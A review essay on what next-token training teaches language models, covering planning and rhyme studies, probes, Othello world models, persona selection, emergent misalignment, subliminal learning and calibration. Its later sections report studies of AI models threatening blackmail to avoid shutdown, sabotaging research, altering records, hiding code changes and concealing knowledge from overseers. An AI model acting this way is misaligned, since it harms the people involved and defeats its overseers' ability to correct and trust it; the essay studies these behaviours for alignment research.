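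Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that next-token training could also make models worse at writing stories. A novel may reveal a secret in a character's past that explains a betrayal earlier in the book, so the author has to plan the secret before writing the betrayal. A model trained on the finished text can predict the secret from the events before it, and might never learn to plan those events. They haven't tested this idea or very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

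Nagarajan and colleagues argue that simple tasks are most informative when a model fails them, because it will then fail more complex tasks too. Frydenlund's results give good reason to doubt this. Next-token models failed to learn single paths from examples of single paths, but learned them from branching trees. The trees are more complex, but they contain easier subproblems. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, so models may learn skills from it that they would not learn from a deliberately minimal task.

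The path-star task also requires an immediate answer. A model that can reason in text first could list the path backwards from the goal and then reverse it, which replaces one hard choice with a series of easy lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on such intermediate steps, but doubt that anyone could easily write them out for a task like storytelling.

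## Evidence from inside trained models

A model completing a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyme word only when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it before starting the line and write towards it. The finished couplet may look the same either way, so to tell which happened, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each token. That activity can show whether a network trained on next-token prediction computes only what the next token requires, or also information that becomes useful later.

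### Probes and interventions

To build a probe, researchers run a network on many texts, record its activity as numbers, and label each text with the fact they are looking for, such as the rhyme the network went on to produce. They then train a simple model, the probe, to predict the label from those numbers. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the numbers, so it can't do much calculation of its own. If it predicts the labels accurately on new texts, the activity contains the fact in a form that is easy to read.

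But the network may not use that fact. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, point out that a position that draws information from the rhyme word will contain the rhyme even if no later step reads it there. A future token can also be predictable without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many future numbers from its activity.

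Researchers can intervene on a model by changing its internal activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Many interventions act on a feature, a direction in the activity that stands for something, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers can set a feature to zero, push the activity in a chosen direction (steering), or copy in activity from a run on another text (patching). If the output changes as predicted, the activity can affect it. Researchers need to be careful, though, when interpreting where an intervention works. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, injected randomly chosen features into small models and found that most of them also had their effect at the last token before the output, though the effect was usually much weaker than that of real rhyme features.

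### A board game learned from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style network on sequences of legal moves. Each token named only a square, so the training text never showed the board or stated the rules. The network learned to produce legal moves, and a probe recovered the position of the discs from the network's activity with high accuracy. In some situations, the researchers could also change the network's moves by altering the board position represented in that activity.

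Only a non-linear probe worked well, so the probe may have computed part of the board state itself instead of just reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe also works if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They could then control the network's moves with simple vector arithmetic. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that this coding suits the network because it has to predict moves for black and white in turn, and the rules are the same for both, so one calculation can serve both players. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board with up to 99 percent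 accuracy.

Other researchers found the board model to be fragile. In 2024 and 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported problems, especially with different boards that allow the same next moves (recounted in Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*). In one test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues took a network trained on the moves of a million games and fine-tuned it to output the whole board (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). The network often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal next moves.

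This result is compatible with high probe accuracy, because a probe shows what someone can extract from a network, while fine-tuning shows what the network relies on when it learns a new task. The network could represent the whole board but represent some squares less reliably than others. Rofin and colleagues found this pattern in an Othello network they trained. Linear probes always read squares that affected the next move more accurately than squares that didn't, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

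### Belief states

A small example shows why a good predictor might keep track of more than the next token. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin flip (0 or 1), and repeats this forever. To predict the next digit, someone who starts reading at a random point has to infer where the machine is in its cycle.

If the first two tokens are "0 1", the machine must have just printed its fixed 0 and fixed 1, so a coin flip comes next. If they are "1 0", there are two equally likely explanations: either the 0 was a coin flip and the fixed 0 comes next, or it was the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 comes next. After either pair, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the pair was "0 1", and has a 75 percent chance of being 1 if the pair was "1 0".

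The probabilities that a reader should give to each hidden state are called a belief state. After "0 1", all the probability is on the coin flip, and after "1 0" it is split evenly between the two fixed tokens. A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this difference. (A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so it could also work out the difference again later.)

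Shai, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether networks keep a belief state. They trained a transformer on the output of an artificial process with three hidden states. A belief state for this process is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. They add up to 1, so the belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Bayes' rule determines the point for each possible text, and together the points form a fractal. The researchers found a plane in the network's activity where the points closely resembled this fractal, even though the network was trained only on tokens.

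This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a representation of the hidden process. However, the researchers had designed the process, so they could calculate the correct belief states, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

### How later tokens shape earlier activity

Each prediction is for one token, but training adds up the losses at all positions. Attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. Lowering the loss on a later token can therefore change what the network computes at much earlier positions. Under teacher forcing, the text is fixed, so the network's predictions can't make the upcoming text easier, but its earlier computations can still help predict it.

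*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a network's activity at one position might help it predict later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. On the *breadcrumbs* account, the features that help most with the next token also help most with later ones, so the network computes information useful for later tokens without any training pressure to do so.

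To separate these, they used *myopic training*, which blocks the training signal from the loss at one position to the activity at earlier positions. Later positions can still use the earlier activity, but training can't adjust it to improve predictions there. If the network does much worse with myopic training, pre-caching was important.

The first experiment used an artificial task that needs pre-caching. The network reads a series of random numbers, and at each step it must output either the current number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. The efficient method is to compute sin(10x) for each number as it arrives and add up the results later, although the sine is useless for the current output. Networks with ordinary training did this, and probes found the sine in their activity. Their error was between 0.003 and 0.1, compared with about 1 to 1.3 for networks with myopic training.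 Always outputting zero gives an error of 1.26.

On ordinary text, by contrast, myopic training raised the loss of a version of GPT-2 only from 3.28 to 3.40 nats. A version that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network still got most of the benefit of the earlier text. Wu and colleagues also trained a network that used the finished normal model's activity at earlier tokens and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so the normal model gave up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones.

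Pre-caching became more important as model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters. These experiments started from models that had already been trained normally, because training the larger ones from scratch would have taken more text than the researchers used.

### Where a feature comes from

Rofin and colleagues wanted to explain why networks learn features that the best next-token predictor could do without. They choose a feature at one position and layer, such as whether the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move. They then divide the training signal into three parts:

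1. The *direct* part comes from the prediction of the next token at that position, through the activity they chose.
2. The *pre-cached* part comes from predictions at later positions that read this activity through attention.
3. The *shared* part comes from all paths that bypass this activity. It can still affect the feature because the network uses the same parameters at every position, so a calculation that training develops for one position also runs at the others.

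The direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up exactly to the whole signal. To compute them, the researchers treat the chosen activity as a constant, which blocks any signal from passing through it. The shared part is the signal that remains. The blocked signal is direct if it came from the loss at the same position and pre-cached if it came from the loss at a later position.

They then train each network twice. After the first run, they fit probes to the finished network to find the direction of each feature. The second run repeats the first exactly, with the same starting values and the same data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they measure how far each part of the signal moves the feature towards its final value. A part's influence is the total of these movements over the whole run.

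For Othello, a square counted as relevant if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the influence of each part.

| Part of the signal | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

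For irrelevant squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero. Because the pre-cached and shared influences were positive, the network still learned these squares, but less well. This explains both why probes can recover the board and why the board model is fragile. The objective isn't the only cause, since the shared influence depends on a design that reuses the same parameters at every position. The evidence comes from a single training run of a six-layer network, and the researchers measured influence only for the 16 central squares, at every fourth move.

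They also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats, roughly doubling perplexity from about 13 to 27. Yet probes could detect parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with and without pre-caching, so the networks could learn simple syntax from the direct and shared signals. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage came, and in the middle layers it influenced this feature more than the direct signal did.

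The gap of 0.76 nats is much larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. Model size can't explain the difference, because the story models were far smaller than GPT-2 and Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching matters more in larger models. The two experiments also used different texts and amounts of training. Some of the gap may arise because myopic training is harder to carry out, since it was much less stable than normal training in the Othello experiment.

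Training a large model twice would be too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time and divided the effect on later predictions by the effect on the next-token prediction. A high ratio suggests a pre-cached feature. Features with very high or very low ratios were often related to code or the formal structure of text. The highest ratio, almost 14,000, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in programs, which makes sense because a definition can affect code far below it.

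They then trained a simple predictor to use the model's activity to guess tokens up to five places beyond the next one. If looking ahead depended on pre-caching, this predictor should rely most on features with high ratios, but a feature's ratio correlated negatively with how much the predictor relied on it. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs account. It suggests that most of the information about upcoming tokens comes from features that also help with the next one. But a correlation across thousands of features could easily miss a few that matter only in special cases, such as poems.

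### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppressing the "rabbit" features could change the second line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", which altered the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

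Jacopin reports that in a random sample of 25 poems from the study, injecting a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

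*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the carrot example on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe the model's activity in words and another to turn the description back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and steered the model with the difference. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

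The steering worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd. The descriptions can also contain invented details, so the steering is better evidence of a plan than the descriptions alone.

### Tests on open models

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, the model represents a future word, and this representation causes it to produce the word. In backward planning, the representation also causes it to choose earlier words that fit. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among the models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening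 them corrected many mistakes.

On couplets, the same models planned much less. Steering the larger ones towards a new rhyme worked about 40 percent of the time, a fairly good rate given that they rhymed correctly only about 60 percent of the time without steering. But the words they wrote before the rhyme under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. Near the end of the second line, the models used the first line to determine the rhyme.

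Maar and colleagues also found planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they steered Gemma 2 9B towards rhymes in "-ight", for example, a line that had read "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line must have led towards it.

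The two studies probably disagree because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while they compared the two wordings, and the steering may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after either. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line's wording could suggest a rhyme, which makes their test more sensitive. But their steering may also have introduced a topic along with a sound. Steering towards "light" and "night" could lead the model to mention golden skies without working back from a chosen ending.

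Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the last word is similar to replacing that word in the prompt, so it would change the rhyme even in a model that looks back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme.

Ma and Rui found much the same in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. But when they replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63 percent of cases. This patching had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, though patching at the last word of the first line worked well. A larger model therefore doesn't necessarily store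 its rhyme at the line break, and a probe can detect a rhyme at a position where the model doesn't use it.

Jacopin tested models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and could not change their rhymes by intervening at the line break. Patching in all the line-break activity from another poem produced that poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Steering at the line break strongly affected the first word of the line instead of the rhyme. In one test, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 samples. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends to small models, and not as a refutation of it.

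### Breadcrumbs and plans

The breadcrumbs account and the evidence of planning can both be right, because the breadcrumbs account concerns why training produces a feature, while the evidence of planning concerns how the finished model uses it. People who write couplets usually choose words that lead up to the rhyme. A network that guesses "rabbit" at the line break can therefore better predict how the next line begins, so training could produce the guess through the direct signal alone. Similarly, guessing "accountant" helps to predict "an". Such a feature would be a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition and part of a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's.

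A representation that affected only the rhyme word, and none of the words before it, would have to come from pre-caching or from parameters shared with other positions. Nobody has traced the training signal behind the rhyme features in Claude, so we don't know which explanation applies to them.

Models also don't seem to plan ahead on most text. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes were no better at predicting a token eight places ahead than a guess based on word frequency. They did far better on couplets, where the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break. Rofin and colleagues' correlation applies to ordinary text, while the poetry studies deliberately chose text in which a later word limits the earlier ones.

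Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan where planning lowers the loss enough to justify the capacity it uses. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" comes up constantly, while rhyming couplets are rare. They add that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, as Bachmann and Nagarajan argued from the path-star failure. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, which may strengthen the pressure to plan.

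## Experiments that change the training text

Text is easier to predict with some idea of who wrote it, so next-token training favours networks that can model many kinds of writer. Many researchers think this explains a lot about how chatbots behave, because a base model can write in the voice of many characters, or personas, and post-training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. If they are right, developers should be able to change a model's behaviour by changing what the training text implies about that character, without changing the loss function.

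### One network, many characters

The pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea in 2022, calling language models simulators and comparing them to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a person pursuing a goal but have no goals themselves. A text predictor can likewise produce the words of a liar or a saint, but those words don't show what the predictor is like.

Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as playing roles, and pointed out that parts of a role can stay undecided. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot may reply that it has thought of an object without having chosen one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

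Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more explicit version in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit the idea to janus, Shanahan and others. They hold that pretraining teaches a network to produce personas based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

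If models learned only word patterns, training on a text should mostly affect how they handle similar text. The simulator account predicts that a model's answers, including its mistakes, will depend on who seems to be speaking. On the role-play account, a character's beliefs and plans may also be undecided until they are fixed by the text. Persona selection predicts that narrow training can change behaviour on unrelated subjects. It also predicts that training on the same response can have different effects under different prompts, because the prompt changes what the response reveals about the speaker.

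Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues offer is weak. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to give that goal as making paperclips, the standard goal of the runaway AI in thought experiments. They doubt that anything in post-training encouraged this, but word association could explain it, since "AI", "secret goal" and "paperclips" often occur together. It is harder to explain another experiment they cite that way. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of such responses.

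### Pretraining on stories of good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves as an AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and a further 50 billion of higher-quality text. The first model trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most documents about AI (about 9 percent of the pretraining text) and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AI systems in the third model's synthetic documents chose misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, while those in the fourth model's documents faced the same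 choices and behaved well.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, in percent.

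| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples had a large effect, even on questions without matching documents, but the evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Each question had two options, which the researchers presented in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would score 50 percent. The model trained with added accounts of misaligned AI chose the misaligned action no more often than chance, and its score didn't rise on the textbook questions. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm, although the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines.

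The benefit of good examples persisted after post-training on example answers and preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with added bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Marks and colleagues cite this study as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, but the study found this effect only when the researchers added the documents late in the base model's training.

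Adding 500 million tokens of good examples near the end of base training gave most of the benefit of adding 5.5 billion throughout.

Since all four models had the same loss and design, the differences come from the text. The models may have learned a character, or they may have learned only which kinds of option tend to be chosen in documents about AI. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computation on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained each one only once and couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

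### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. They named this effect emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

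According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear in controls where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but the user had wanted it for educational purposes. So neither fine-tuning in general nor insecure code alone was enough to cause the effect.

Persona selection explains this as an inference about the speaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network initially gives a 1 percent probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious programmer would slip in a security hole half the time and a careful one only 1 percent of the time. After one such example, Bayes' rule gives

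P(malicious | insecure code) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

and a second example raises the probability to about 96 percent. If the user asked for insecure code, both programmers would probably write it, so the example reveals nothing about which one is speaking and the probability stays at 1 percent. Researchers have turned this into a remedy called inoculation prompting. They keep the insecure code but change the training prompts to request it, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned.

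*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. The two explanations overlap, because a model that lost its training as a helpful assistant might fall back on other characters from its pretraining text. But erosion alone doesn't explain why the reason for writing the code matters so much.

Evidence from inside GPT-4o favours the persona account. Marks and colleagues describe a study that found a feature in the network that was more active after this kind of fine-tuning. Strengthening the feature made misaligned behaviour more common, and suppressing it made such behaviour less common. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on something the network had already learned from text about people.

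Tice and colleagues found that their added stories of well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. This result is compatible with the persona account. By the calculation above, if better pretraining text cut the initial probability of a malicious Assistant from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, two examples of insecure code would still raise it to about 71 percent.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

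Persona selection is harder to reconcile with a result that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the model without the instruction, on these lists. The student went from naming the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time to about 60 percent. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

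Misalignment spread the same way. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it misaligned, then had it write lists of numbers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on these lists gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the controls.

The trait generally failed to pass between models that had started from different parameters, and it didn't appear when the researchers put the lists of numbers in the student's prompt instead of training the student on them. If the meaning of the numbers held some clue about owls that people miss, the trait should have appeared in those cases too.

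A calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that separates the teacher from the student, and let J measure how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, its first step moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

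Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It requires the two networks to have started from the same parameters. It also covers only one small step and doesn't determine which traits will pass on, so the experiments are still needed to show that a love of owls does.

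Subliminal learning shows that a trait can spread without the training text describing any character. This doesn't undermine the persona explanation of the insecure-code results, where the meaning of the prompt clearly mattered, but it does complicate experiments in which a model trains on text written by a copy of itself. Tice and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having unrelated models write their documents.

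### Teaching Claude with advice and stories

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. In a fictional test, an AI agent working for a company reads emails and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of this behaviour and a remedy for it.

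They concluded that Claude's safety training had left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as its pretraining text had led it to expect an AI to act in such a story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, since another name should make the model rely less on the character that post-training had shaped.

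Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like those in three tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

They got an equally good result from a dataset less similar to the test, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. It contained 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the largest set of test-like examples. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate was 19 percent.

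In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI, then on a small set of ordinary chats. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many of the stories showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly or setting healthy boundaries. The researchers don't know whether these themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

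Persona selection explains more easily than word patterns why training on advice about someone else's dilemma would stop a model from committing blackmail, because a decent character would both give thoughtful advice and refuse to commit blackmail. But a model can also learn general ethical reasoning without treating it as part of a character. Subliminal learning may contribute too, since Sonnet 4 wrote the advice it was trained on while following instructions that the researchers left out of the training examples. Cloud and colleagues produced their owl numbers in a similar way, although here the visible text is a far more obvious source of the effect.

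### Why good behaviour often stays narrow

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, its follow-up research also found models altering records and hiding a code change in simulated workplaces.

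These findings are compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports both successes and failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on situations like the test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on the advice and stories worked, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

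However, the persona account does not easily explain why 10,000 examples of refusing to misbehave improve an assistant only narrowly, when 6,000 examples of insecure code can make it seem malicious. One possible explanation is that declining a chance to blackmail someone reveals little about a character, because most would decline, while few would sneak a security hole into a stranger's program. But even weak evidence should add up over 10,000 examples. Another explanation is that the examples also fit a character who behaves well only in that kind of situation. This may be true, but it makes the account less useful for forecasting, because almost any result will fit some character.

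Marks and colleagues run a similar risk when they explain mistakes that no human-like character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was portraying the Assistant badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. To test this explanation, researchers would need to identify the character the network represents before seeing how it behaves, as the study of GPT-4o's features begins to do.

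### Personas after reinforcement learning

Even if post-training selects a persona, it could also change the network in other ways. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message that promised either a probability problem, which Claude tends to prefer, or a harmful request, depending on a coin flip. Claude wrote the coin result that led to the probability problem 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed predictions outside the Assistant's own turns, which should not have changed if the model were purely a predictor playing one character.

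There are several possible explanations. In the operating system view, the network has no goals of its own, and the Assistant's preferences have merely carried over into other text. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the router view, which falls between these two, a simple mechanism chooses among personas.

A router that chooses between personas could mislead people even if none of the personas lies. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial would be sincere, and researchers who studied only the personas would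 find no dishonesty in either of them, even though the system as a whole hides what it knows.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to develop mechanisms that aren't part of any persona. Game-playing networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning from random starting parameters, without human examples and so without any characters to reuse. A language model starts with many personas, and Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse them because this is simpler than building something new. They expect the advantage of reuse to weaken as developers do more post-training, especially on tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly. A model could also learn to seek reward itself, whatever character it is playing.

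Post-training increased greatly during 2025, but by early 2026 Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona account becoming less accurate. This was their impression from working with the models, and they had not measured it.

The controlled evidence is limited. Tice and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues applied it to four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku, and the versions trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. However, the tasks rewarded only harmless behaviour, so they pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. A harder test would be to train the four base models from *Alignment Pretraining* with the same long course of reinforcement learning on programming or business tasks, where cheating is sometimes rewarded, and measure how much of the gap between them remains.

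## Comparisons before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the assistants trained from it can show which behaviours come from post-training. The comparison can't always isolate the effect of the training objective, because post-training changes the training text as well as the loss. Some studies narrow down the cause by testing a model at several stages of training.

### Confidence before and after

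OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated and that its calibration was worse after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as the general pattern and notes that calibration gets worse even when post-training makes answers more accurate.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured calibration before and after post-training in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They asked multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each of the four options. They sorted these probabilities into ten bands and compared each band's average with the share of its options that were correct. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for the base models and 22 for the post-trained models in their usual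 chat format, although accuracy had risen from 68 to 73 percent. The gap grew much more in some models than in others, from 6 to 11 points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 6 to 42 in Gemma 3 4B.

Most of the gap came from the training itself, since it was still 19 points when the researchers left out the chat format. The format also affected the models' confidence in an answer, which was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answer appeared as the assistant's reply than when the user supplied the same answer.

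A change of objective could produce such overconfidence. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two answers, and A has a 60 percent chance of being right and B a 40 percent chance. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Now suppose that training instead gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

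0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. The model should always answer A, and its probabilities no longer show that A is wrong 40 percent of the time.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this kind of explanation on questions with free-text answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Like Kalai and colleagues, they argue that correcting a base model's miscalibration would be an easy way to lower its loss. But a model that writes one token at a time can make this correction only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up giving a particular answer. They therefore expected base models that answer immediately to be well calibrated, but not necessarily models that reason first or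 have been trained with rewards or preferences.

Results from more than 650 evaluations, on models with up to 72 billion parameters, mostly agreed. Nearly all the base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, and small ones were as well calibrated as large ones. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one.

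One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the training objective by following Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, through two stages of post-training. After fine-tuning on example answers, which keeps the next-token loss, the model's calibration was still fairly good. It was much worse after direct preference optimization, which replaces that loss.

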